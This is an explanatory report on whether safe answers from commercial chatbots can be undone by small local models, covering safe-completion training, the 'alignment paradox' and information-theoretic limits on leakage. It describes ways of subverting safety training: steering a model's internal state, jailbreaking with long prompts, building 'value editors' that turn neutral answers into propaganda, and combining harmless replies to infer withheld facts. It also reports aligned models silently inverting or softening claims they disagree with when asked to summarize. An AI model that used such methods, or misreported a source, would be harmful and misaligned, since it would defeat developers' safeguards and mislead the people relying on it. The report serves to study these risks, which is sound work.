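# Can a small local model undo a safe AI answer? The evidence on how durable safety fine-tuning is

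## Safety fine-tuning, safe answers and models run at home

Safety fine-tuning is extra training, done after a language model's main training run, that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or limit what it says in reply. This is why a chatbot asked for help with a weapon usually apologizes or answers in generalities. People with a good home computer can also run a smaller language model that no company supervises. If someone can paste the chatbot's careful answer into that smaller model and get back what the chatbot left out, safety fine-tuning on the big commercial models protects less than it appears to.

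### From raw model to assistant

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a fairly short program uses to predict the next fragment of a text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time it predicts wrongly. The trained model holds many facts and can continue nearly any text, whether a sonnet or a manual on poisoning.

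Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second system scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests.

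Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It then trained the models to refuse certain unsafe requests. Filtering affects what information a model learns, whereas a model trained to refuse can still contain information that it has learned not to give out.

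### Hosted models and downloaded copies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on machines they control. Users send requests over the internet and receive text but never the weights, so the provider can add other safeguards around the model. With GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI runs classifiers (separate programs that check for dangerous content) and monitors the model's use of tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter refusal setting for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

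A provider can also replace or withdraw a hosted model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a replacement made before the model's public release in November. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions and found that an early one, with the outside classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated version refused all of them. With the full production safeguards in place, the model had refused throughout.

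An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot see the requests made to it, add a filter, correct a fault or take the file back. Releasing a safer version does not change the copies people already have. It is still easier, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted, to strip filters from a downloaded copy than to teach it new dangerous skills, which takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

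That is presumably why OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model before releasing it. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, and concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber capability. Developers need to assess such risks before releasing open weights because they can't withdraw them afterwards, as they could a hosted model.

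### What runs at home in late 2026

A small local model is one that fits on a single graphics card. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed such models in August 2025 and listed ones with about 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. Memory sets the upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. At the common two bytes per parameter, a 33-billion-parameter model needs 66 gigabytes and does not fit. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 17 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text it is processing.

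Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December, when it was among the strongest models. Epoch AI adds that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

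That survey is over a year old, and both local and frontier models have improved since. Open-weight models, counting those of any size, are still only months behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best of them four months behind the best closed models on average, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the leading open models do not run on a gaming graphics card. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match the slightly older GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months, a guess that may be optimistic because Osman is enthusiastic about home hardware. A reasonable estimate is that a small local model in late 2026 trails the frontier by about a year, and by more on messy practical work.

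### Refusals and safe completions

For years OpenAI trained its assistants either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how this approach fails. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3 answered the first in full but refused the second, which was worded in a slightly more sinister way, with a one-line apology. Training had taught o3 to react to apparent intent, which a user can change by rewording the question.

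The problem is worst with dual-use requests, where the same information could help a student or a saboteur. If a developer's only choices are to have the model answer fully or refuse, it will either turn away virology students or occasionally give a dangerous protocol to someone who would misuse it. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose judging the answer, so that the model gives only as much detail as is harmless no matter who is asking. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, declined to give the fireworks figures. It instead referred the user to published standards, manufacturers' data sheets and licensed professionals, and offered to draw up a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

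A safe answer can be a refusal, which gives none of the content asked for, or a safe completion, which helps as far as the safety policy allows but leaves out the dangerous detail. The withheld content is whatever a full answer would have included that the safe answer does not. The distinction is blurry in practice (the fireworks reply opens with "Sorry" but is then fairly useful), but a template with blanks gives a second model much more to work with than a bare apology does.

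### How the training works

OpenAI begins with supervised examples. To make them, it gives a reasoning model a request and the written policy for that kind of content, records the reasoning and the answer, and discards examples whose answers a judge model rates as unsafe. It then trains a new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. The examples teach the model to answer harmless requests directly, to give high-level guidance where policy restricts the subject without forbidding it, and to refuse politely, with reasons and alternatives, where no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

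Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. Two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the final reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer is very helpful but breaks the policy in a minor way, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, so its reward is 0.45. An outline that is less helpful but stays within the policy, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours the outline. A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal has s = 1, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is also 0.1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so a refusal that offers either can get a higher reward.

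OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not a working procedure. Intent still matters in some cases. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

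Both scores in the reward depend only on the request and the final answer. A grader could in principle give a lower score to an outline whose gap any reader could fill, since such an outline lowers the barrier. But the formula has no term for what happens when the user takes the answer elsewhere, such as to a local model.

### GPT-5 against o3

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3. They also compared two smaller experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects, and an automated grader scored four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Outside reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests, using their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. A separate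 test covered 620 requests related to biological risk.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that reviewers rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same, experimental pair | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How often reviewers found the answer more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| The same, experimental pair | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Unsafe biorisk answers with moderate or high potential harm, o3 and GPT-5 | 42.7% | 14.7% |

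The last row counts only answers that had already failed, so it measures how bad the failures were and not how frequent.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in architecture, data and general ability, so some of its lead must come from those differences. The experimental pair is the cleaner test, and its safety gains are narrower. On the automated grader's scores, safety improved for dual-use requests, stayed about the same for benign and malicious ones, and fell slightly for malicious requests about illicit activity. The gain in helpfulness is large in both comparisons, but part of it follows from how the automated grader scores answers. A bare refusal gets 1 out of 4 by definition, so a model that replaces bare refusals with advice and alternatives is bound to score higher. OpenAI did all of this work on its own models. There is decent evidence that safe completions are safer and more useful as answers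 that a person reads. The graders scored each answer as it stood and did not test whether a second model could complete it.

OpenAI has continued to use this approach. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that every GPT-5 model uses it, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a section headed "Safe Completions", as does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in late October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra. The term may have become broader, however. OpenAI now reports a "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that its policies do not disallow, and a plain refusal would presumably count towards it. OpenAI probably still multiplies two scores to calculate the reward, but this is not certain because the Astra section gives results without restating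 the reward.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring more helpful answers that stayed within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe answers that give reasons and offer alternatives, and proposes a method that keeps the refusal and adds constructive content around it.

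### A recipe with one ingredient missing

Suppose a restaurant trains an AI assistant to talk about its food but not to reveal the spice in its orange cake. When a visitor asks for the recipe, the assistant lists the flour, eggs, oranges, steps and oven temperature but leaves out the spice. At home, the visitor pastes this answer into a small local model and asks for the whole recipe. The local model gives a complete recipe that includes cardamom.

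The cardamom can only have come from three places. The first is the safe answer. If the assistant mentioned crushing the pods and sieving out the husks, it had more or less named the spice. (Researchers have tried to measure how much safe answers give away like this.) The second is the local model's own knowledge, since its training data included plenty of orange cakes, many with cardamom. In that case the visitor could have skipped the restaurant and asked the local model directly. The third is an outside source, such as a cookbook, a web search or the visitor's own memory of the taste. Rewriting by itself adds no facts. If none of the three supplies the spice, the local model will probably still write a full, confident recipe, but with the wrong spice, such as cinnamon.

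The sources can also combine. A remark about sieving might narrow the choice to a few spices, and a model that knows some baking could then pick the right one when it would have missed without the hint. To find out whether that has happened, a tester has to ask the local model for the recipe twice, once with the safe answer and once without, and check both results against the real cake. No published study appears to have done this from end to end with a safe answer and a small local model, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

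The local model must also comply with the request. Many open-weight models have safety fine-tuning and might refuse as well, but people circulate altered versions, here called unaligned models, that rarely do. The kind of safe answer the visitor starts from also matters. A bare refusal leaves the visitor with almost nothing beyond the local model's knowledge and outside sources. A safe completion adds an outline, and since 2025 OpenAI has been training its models to make that outline as helpful as the policy permits.

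## The argument that better alignment makes answers easier to reverse

Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss university, and Roland Aydin of Hamburg University of Technology think better safety training may make a commercial model's answers easier to misuse. They argue that teaching a model to tell good from bad also makes its behaviour easier to reverse, and that one way to do so is to pass its answers to a second model. If they are right, better safety training on large commercial models would help people who use a small local model to reverse those answers.

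West and Aydin (2024) called this the AI alignment paradox in *There and Back Again*. (Alignment means training a model to act on its developers' goals and values, and safety fine-tuning is one part of it.) They wrote that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious". In March 2025, the computing magazine Communications of the ACM published a revised version, *The AI Alignment Paradox*, as an opinion column. In the column, West and Aydin changed "is" to "may be" and asked other researchers to formalize and investigate the idea. Neither version contains an experiment.

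### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that a model cannot recognize good behaviour without also recognizing bad behaviour. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour. West and Aydin cite the example of Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic presents as a way to achieve harmlessness.

West and Aydin's next premise is that alignment training sharpens this distinction until "good versus bad" is a separate quality inside the model, independent of an answer's subject or style. Their last premise is that a separate quality is easy to flip, because it can be changed without damaging the rest of the answer, as would happen if it were mixed in with everything else.

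The claim about recognizing good and bad is hard to dispute. The other two are empirical, and West and Aydin support them with three cases. In one of them, an attacker who has a model's weights alters its internal state while it runs. That state is a long list of numbers, and for a question that the model could answer neutrally or with a pro-Putin slant, the two states differ by about the same amount whatever the question:

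v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c

Here v(x) is the state just before a neutral answer to question x, v⁺(x) is the state just before a slanted one, and c is the fixed difference. Adding c pushes the answer towards the slant, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The more cleanly training separates the two kinds of state, the more reliably a single c works.

An attacker without the weights can instead jailbreak the model by reworking the question. West and Aydin cite theoretical work by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, who found that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining trace of bad behaviour. Developers would therefore want to remove every trace, but West and Aydin think that doing so makes the model better at distinguishing good from bad, and so easier to jailbreak.

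### The value editor

In the case closest to that of the visitor with the local model, the unmodified aligned model answers as usual, and then a second model rewrites the answer to express different values while changing as little else as possible. West and Aydin call this second model a value editor. In their example, it changes "Putin initiated a military operation in Ukraine" to "Putin was provoked into a special operation in Ukraine".

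West and Aydin compare the editor's job to translation, and think that many freely available models could learn it. A rogue actor could then leave the difficult work of understanding the question and composing a good answer to the commercial model, and use the editor only to adjust the result. They imagine an autocratic state that cannot afford to train its own chatbot, so it sets up a website that forwards its citizens' questions to a foreign one and edits the replies before passing them on.

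To learn to turn neutral text into propaganda, an editor needs examples of the same text in both versions. An aligned model will usually refuse to write the propaganda version of a neutral text, but it will readily turn propaganda into neutral text because its training rewarded such corrections. Reversing each correction gives the editor an example to learn from. Machine translation researchers have long produced training data this way. West and Aydin conclude that a better-aligned model will make these corrections more "eagerly and precisely", and that editors will improve as a result.

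This is a claim about a trend, so supporting it would require showing that value editors improve as the models behind them become better aligned, not just that someone can build one. No one appears to have published that comparison, any direct test of a value editor, or a rebuttal of the claim.

The "eagerly" half has some indirect support. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully 22 versions of language models summarized 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were the same except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made the opposite claim. A faithful summary reports the document's claim in either case. Every aligned model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

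The gap was wider for larger models, at 7.2 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 for the 70-billion version. It also widened sharply during preference training, in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. On safety-related documents, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the source, without flagging the change, 6.2% of the time before that stage and 46.9% afterwards. When Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model without the safety examples, its faithfulness to such documents after preference training was 7.5 points higher, so safety training does seem to cause part of the effect. These models altered claims that conflicted with their training even when told only to summarize, so they would presumably be at least as likely to do so if someone asked for a correction.

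A value editor needs precise examples, in which only the slant changes, but the models in this study responded in many different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the widest gap, declined to summarize nearly half of the safety-related documents it disagreed with and inverted very few. One of Google's Gemma models often reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. On real health-misinformation posts from the internet, when the models failed, they usually softened the claim, and they reversed it in only 2 of 4,592 responses. These results don't rule out precise corrections on request, but the study gives no reason to expect that better alignment makes such corrections more precise.

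### Rewriting in the safe direction

There is much better evidence that a model can rewrite another model's answer to make it safer. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained models with at most about 3 billion parameters to improve the answers of models with 13 to 70 billion. Some made answers more ethical, others more factual or more helpful, and a simple classifier determined which of these changes each answer needed. On the team's own test questions, two automatic judges consistently preferred the rewritten answers, even to those from the developers' own chat versions of the large models.

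All of these models are long out of date, but the team's explanation of why the method should work is still useful. Ngweta and colleagues describe a model's internal representation of its answer to x as a sum of content and style:

φ(x) = f(x) + θ₁T₁(x) + θ₂T₂(x) + …

The term f(x) is the content. Each T is a style, such as politeness, and each θ is the strength of that style in the model's answers. Content is hard to learn because it involves memorizing a lot of knowledge, whereas a style is a fairly simple shift. The small model receives an answer that already contains the content, so it only has to learn the shift.

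The team illustrated this with artificial data, using a complicated function for the content and two fixed shifts for the styles. A simple program could learn the shifts from 500 examples, but that was far too few to learn the content. The result follows largely from this setup, and real answers do not divide so neatly into content and style.

The formula closely resembles West and Aydin's, with a fixed offset added to something that otherwise stays the same. It gives the aligned and unaligned versions of a model the same f(x), so it assumes that alignment leaves nothing out of the answer. If alignment changed only the strengths of the styles, a value editor could subtract what an aligner adds, and the paradox would look quite plausible. But if an answer is missing content, changing its style does not restore that content.

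*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, September 2026) studied how to repair training data that contained bad medical advice, a task where the facts matter. Epifano gave a lightweight Google model 1,712 questions with harmful answers and asked it to replace each answer with an accurate, safe one in the same tone and at about the same length. The replacement had to give real advice instead of sending the reader to a doctor. A judge model scored the answers for bad advice, and the average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7. Only 14 replacements still scored above 50.

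That almost completely reverses the advice. The rewriter replaced incorrect medical claims with correct ones, which it must have learned in its own training, rather than just rearranging the words or deleting the harmful parts. Epifano also had 685 of the bad answers reworded with their claims kept intact, and the advice stayed as bad as before, with the average score moving only from 81.6 to 82.9. (The rewording was not always faithful. In one answer, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe".) The large improvement came when the rewriter could also draw on its training, where sound medical advice is common.

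### Deleting and adding

A model can make an answer safe by removing something, which only requires recognizing what should go. Reversing the removal is usually harder because a second model has to produce the missing item. Suppose the restaurant sells two orange cakes that differ only in their spice, one with cardamom and the other with cinnamon. If the assistant leaves out the spice and gives no hint of it, both recipes lead to the same safe answer, and no model, however well trained, can tell from that answer which cake the visitor ate.

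West and Aydin's example avoids this difficulty. The sentence mentions the military operation both before and after the edit, and the edit adds only an opinion, which the propagandist already has. Their whole column is about slant, and for slant the argument is fairly convincing. An editor could probably also strip the warnings from an answer that contains all the facts, but it can't recover figures from a safe completion that left them out.

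How easily an answer can be reversed also depends on the kind of harm. An editor can make good medical advice dangerous just by making it wrong, which it can do in many ways. Instructions for doing something dangerous, however, have to be right to be useful. An editor that invents a plausible figure has therefore succeeded with the medical advice but failed with the instructions, although both answers might look equally alarming to someone who cannot check them.

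The same asymmetry weakens the case for training an editor with an aligned model's help. That approach starts with bad texts, which the aligned model then cleans up. Propaganda is easy to find or write, but anyone training an editor to restore dangerous technical details would need texts that already contain them, which is the information they were missing. The value editor therefore supports the argument well for opinions but poorly for withheld facts, unless the facts come from somewhere else.

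### Out of the aligned model's reach

West and Aydin argue that developers cannot resolve the paradox by aligning their models better still, because value editors work "outside of the purview of the aligned models that they subvert". The editing starts after the aligned model has produced its answer, so further training cannot stop it. If the rest of their argument holds, such training would help the people who build editors.

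The developer does lose control of the text once the user has it, but still decides what goes into it. A local model can change an answer's neutral tone, but it can't restore a figure that the original model left out unless the local model or the user's other sources have it. Withholding content can therefore still have an effect after the user copies the answer to another machine.

The example of the autocratic website is also somewhat dated, because a government that cannot afford to train a chatbot from scratch can now download an open-weight model a few months behind the best and tune that instead. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue similarly that censors can use alignment methods as readily as safety researchers can. According to press reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse,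 about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Unlike West and Aydin, who worry about outsiders undoing the training, Ball and Hackemann worry about whoever controls it. But their examples suggest that states and companies that want a slanted chatbot mostly slant it through training or hidden instructions, and have no need to edit someone else's.

### Model raising

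West and Aydin offered no fix in their column, but three months later they and three colleagues proposed one in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). They describe current alignment as "lipstick on a pig", because developers add values only after a model has acquired its knowledge and skills. They would instead teach a model values from the start of pretraining, so that its knowledge and values are hard to separate.

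Most of the proposal concerns the training text. Developers would rewrite it as the experience of a single narrator, so the model would read that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today. Facts would come with a setting and a moral. For example, a kind grandfather might explain forestry and teach some stewardship. The narrator would take part in conversations instead of overhearing them, and would meet simple ideas before difficult ones, starting with definitions of honesty and reaching ethical dilemmas in journalism much later.

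Aydin and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Someone has to choose the values at the outset. Companies may prefer a neutral base model that they can adapt to many products. There is so much text that existing models, with their superficial alignment, would have to do the rewriting. They also accept that the method may not be enough by itself and could serve as an extra layer of protection.

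Drechsler and Plump (2026) note in *Formal Raising* that the proposal also leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values a model has absorbed. They would add explicit rules, ranked by priority, for a program to check. If protecting life ranks above telling the truth, for example, the system may lie to an attacker who asks where someone is. They concede that such a check is only as good as the description of the situation that the program receives. Their paper amends the proposal more than it rebuts it, and it does not address what happens to an answer after the model has given it.

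There has been one substantial test, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes West and Aydin. The team trained several 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text. Another model wrote short first-person comments based on a written set of values, and the team inserted them into about a tenth of the documents. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only at the end, and some never. All the models then went through the same post-training.

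The models that saw the comments from the beginning followed the written values best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, they also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the models that saw the comments late. In an earlier round with smaller models and less text, the difference was only about 4 points. Every model that had seen the comments, early or late, was harder to jailbreak than the ones that had not. This is evidence against the paradox's prediction that better-aligned models should be easier to jailbreak, although the tests did not include the extremely long prompts covered by the theoretical work.

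The team then interfered with the finished models, either by suppressing the internal signal associated with refusal or by slightly changing the format of the conversation. Both changes destroyed the models' resistance to harmful requests, and the models that had seen the comments lost the most. Minder and colleagues suggest the paradox as a possible explanation, since a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier to find and cancel. The larger loss may also be partly because the models that refused best had more resistance to lose. The values held up better. After the same interference, the models that had the comments from the start still followed the written values most closely and chose best in the dilemmas. The results therefore roughly match what West and Aydin would predict for refusals, but not for values. These are small models, though, and the team does not know whether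 the pattern holds in models of commercial size.

These tests involved interfering with the models themselves, not editing their answers. A raised model still produces ordinary text, which a user can copy anywhere. By West and Aydin's reasoning, a model with firmer values would correct bad texts more readily, making it more useful to someone building a value editor. Model raising might make the model itself much harder to corrupt without preventing a second model from rewriting its answers.

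## How much withheld information a safe answer contains

Whether a value editor or an ordinary local model rewrites a safe answer, it needs a source for its facts. Information theory can measure how much of the withheld content the safe answer reveals, which limits how much a second model can recover from that answer.

### Measuring what is missing

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty before it lands. For withheld content W that could take several values, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

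H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of a possible value w and the sum covers all the possible values. If the restaurant's secret spice is equally likely to be any of eight, H(W) is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list are enough to find it. Entropy is lower when there is an obvious guess. If nine in ten such cakes contain cardamom and the other seven spices share the remaining tenth equally, H(W) is only about 0.75 bits, and leaving out the spice hides very little.

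Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For the withheld content W and a safe answer S, it is

I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S)

where H(W|S) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read S. If the safe answer has no connection with the spice, the mutual information is zero. If it names the spice, the mutual information is the full 3 bits.

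### A limit on what rewriting can recover

Call the user's question Q, the small local model M and that model's output Z. Suppose the local model produces Z from the question and the safe answer alone, without a web search or any help from the user. Then

I(W;Z|Q,M) ≤ I(W;S|Q,M)

The vertical bar means "given". The right side is the information about the withheld content that the safe answer adds for someone who already has the question and the local model. The left side is the information that the local model's output adds for the same person, and it can never be larger. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The limit holds however capable the local model is, and whether or not it makes random choices as it writes. The application to a safe answer and a local model is new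 in this report, so it has not had the scrutiny that the theorem has.

Suppose four of the eight spices come as pods or seeds and four as powders. The assistant's remark about sieving out husks rules out the powders, so the safe answer reveals 1 bit. The other 2 bits have to come from the local model itself or from an outside source. Without them, the local model can only guess among the four remaining spices, and it will be wrong three times in four.

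The odds get worse quickly when an answer leaves out several details. With ten blanks and four equally likely options for each, 20 bits are missing, and a guess at all ten is right about once in a million. (Details in a real procedure are rarely independent or equally likely, so an informed guesser would do better than that.)

The safe answer can also reveal withheld information when combined with the local model's knowledge. In the third row below, the model can narrow the spice to two candidates, and the remark about sieving happens to rule one out.

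| Situation | Bits from the local model | Bits the safe answer adds | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, model knows nothing about the cake | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Remark about sieving, model knows nothing about the cake | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Remark about sieving, model has narrowed it to two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model already knows the spice | 3 | 0 | 0 |

How much a safe answer reveals therefore depends on who reads it. If the assistant mentions that the cake has the same spice as a Swedish bun, a model trained on a few Scandinavian cookbooks can identify the spice, but someone who knows nothing about Swedish buns can't. That is why M appears on both sides of the inequality.

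Reviewers who decide which documents to make public have a similar problem. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) divided information into a large part that is already widely known and a small set under review, then looked for items whose release would make a protected fact easier to infer. Existing techniques gave some protection, but a system's ability to infer facts may not predict its ability to prevent inference. A developer therefore can't assume that a very capable model will identify which of its own hints matter.

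### Two ways to reach zero

A stock refusal depends only on the question, so I(W;S|Q,M) is zero. The restaurant's assistant would give the same apology whether the cake contained cardamom or cinnamon. This holds only if the refusal doesn't depend on the withheld fact. If the assistant answers "no" when the visitor asks about cinnamon or nutmeg but declines to discuss cardamom, the refusal reveals that the cake contains cardamom.

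The same quantity is also zero when the local model already contains the fact, because no uncertainty is left. Even an answer that named the spice would add nothing. The safe answer contributes zero bits in both cases, but the visitor goes home with nothing in the first and with the whole recipe in the second. The inequality limits only the safe answer's contribution, not how much harm the local model could do without it.

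Mutual information is also an average. If one answer in a hundred names the spice and the others reveal nothing, the average is 0.03 bits, but a visitor who gets that answer learns all 3 bits. Bits do not measure harm, so one bit that separates a working method from a failed one may matter more than a thousand bits of routine detail.

### Adversaries who infer

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) built a theory of AI safety on measuring how much withheld information a model's answers contain. They argue that developers mostly defend against a "security adversary", who tries to make a model produce a forbidden text, as in a jailbreak. Such an attack either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the output is in the forbidden set. An "inferential adversary" wants particular information and may be able to work it out from replies that are each acceptable. A model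 could resist every jailbreak and still be useful to an inferential adversary.

Glukhov and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2025. It includes an experiment in which small open models benefited from a larger model's harmless replies, but its definitions and proofs are more relevant to this section.

They measure leakage by how far the adversary's beliefs move. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to a forbidden answer before seeing any replies, and p₁ the probability afterwards. For a question with one forbidden answer, the leakage in bits is

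p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although an adversary at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by p₁ gives 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 for the second. In the cake example, a hint that raises the probability of cardamom from one in eight to one in four scores 0.25 bits, and naming the spice scores 3.

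If there are several forbidden answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them. Permitted answers do not count, which is the main difference from mutual information. By this measure, a local model that confidently fills the gap with cinnamon has extracted nothing from the safe answer, because cinnamon is harmless and the developer was not trying to hide it.

In an appendix, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the data-processing inequality also holds for their measure, so once the adversary has collected the replies, processing them further cannot raise the expected leakage. This is probably the closest published result to the inequality for safe answers and local models.

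### What censorship costs

The paper calls a safeguard an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the expected leakage from k replies at or below a chosen limit ε. The limit must hold for the most revealing set of k questions and for every state of prior knowledge the developer has decided to guard against. For example, the developer might guard against an adversary who has already used a local model to rule out most of the possibilities.

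If a developer limits each reply's leakage to ε, k replies together leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. The extra term is needed because two replies can reveal nothing separately but everything together. For example, one might say that the spice is in the third jar, and the other might list the jars in order. Safe-completion training scores answers one at a time, so its reward would not account for this combined leakage. *Bits Leaked per Query* proves that the minimum number of questions an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks.

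To show what a censorship mechanism could look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a survey method that protects people's privacy by adding chance to their answers. The provider passes on the model's real reply with probability t, and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The probability is

t = min(ε / L, 1)

where L is the largest expected leakage from any single question. If L is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.05, and the user gets a real reply one time in twenty. Since blanks are useless, the model's expected usefulness also falls to 5% of what it was.

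Even then, a persistent user could ask twenty times and have a 64% chance of getting at least one real reply. To limit all twenty replies to 0.1 bits in total, the provider could give a real reply only once in every 400 requests. No company would sell such a chatbot, and Glukhov and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. It is also hard to see how a provider could calculate L, which is a maximum over every question that anyone might ask.

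A more general theorem covers every safeguard that meets the definition. An honest user who wants to learn something from a reply can learn at most

ε + R + P

R is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer to the honest user's question if the user already knew the answer to a malicious one. P is the amount of information the reply gives about permitted answers to the malicious question. The theorem uses the malicious question and prior knowledge that make R + P smallest.

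For a baker, R is large because knowing how to make a weapon would not help them bake, so the ceiling is too high to matter. R is small for a virology student whose question is almost the same as a saboteur's, so the student can learn little more than the saboteur is allowed to learn, unless the reply mostly teaches permitted things. A safe completion is meant to be that kind of reply.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". The theorem supports this for questions that overlap closely with malicious ones. For other questions, its limit on what a user can learn may be far above what they would have learned anyway, so the theorem does not show how large the loss would be in practice.

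*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in the internal representations that models compute from data. Whenever a representation was useful for its intended task, an adversary could use it to infer some other attribute of the data even more successfully. This held for every training method and model architecture tested. But the leaked attribute need not be the one the developer wants to hide, so the result only loosely supports the claim about safe answers.

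### Facts that a model has but cannot produce

The accounting so far treats a fact as either present in the local model or absent from it. That is too simple, because the standard measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard sense it contains the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power could break the code, but it is useless to anyone who can't. They propose measuring usable information instead:

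I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and H_V is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader uses the best of them. The amount by which H_V falls when the reader is given X is how much X helps that reader predict Y. By this measure, decoding a message creates information, so the data-processing inequality fails.

*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the original theorem still holds, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea with a measure of how much structure a reader with limited computing power can learn from data.

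A local model's weights can be like the coded message. If they contain the spice, the safe answer adds zero bits in the standard sense, but the model may fail to name the spice until the rest of the recipe is in its prompt. So a visitor whose local model contains information about cardamom cakes might still gain something from asking the restaurant first.

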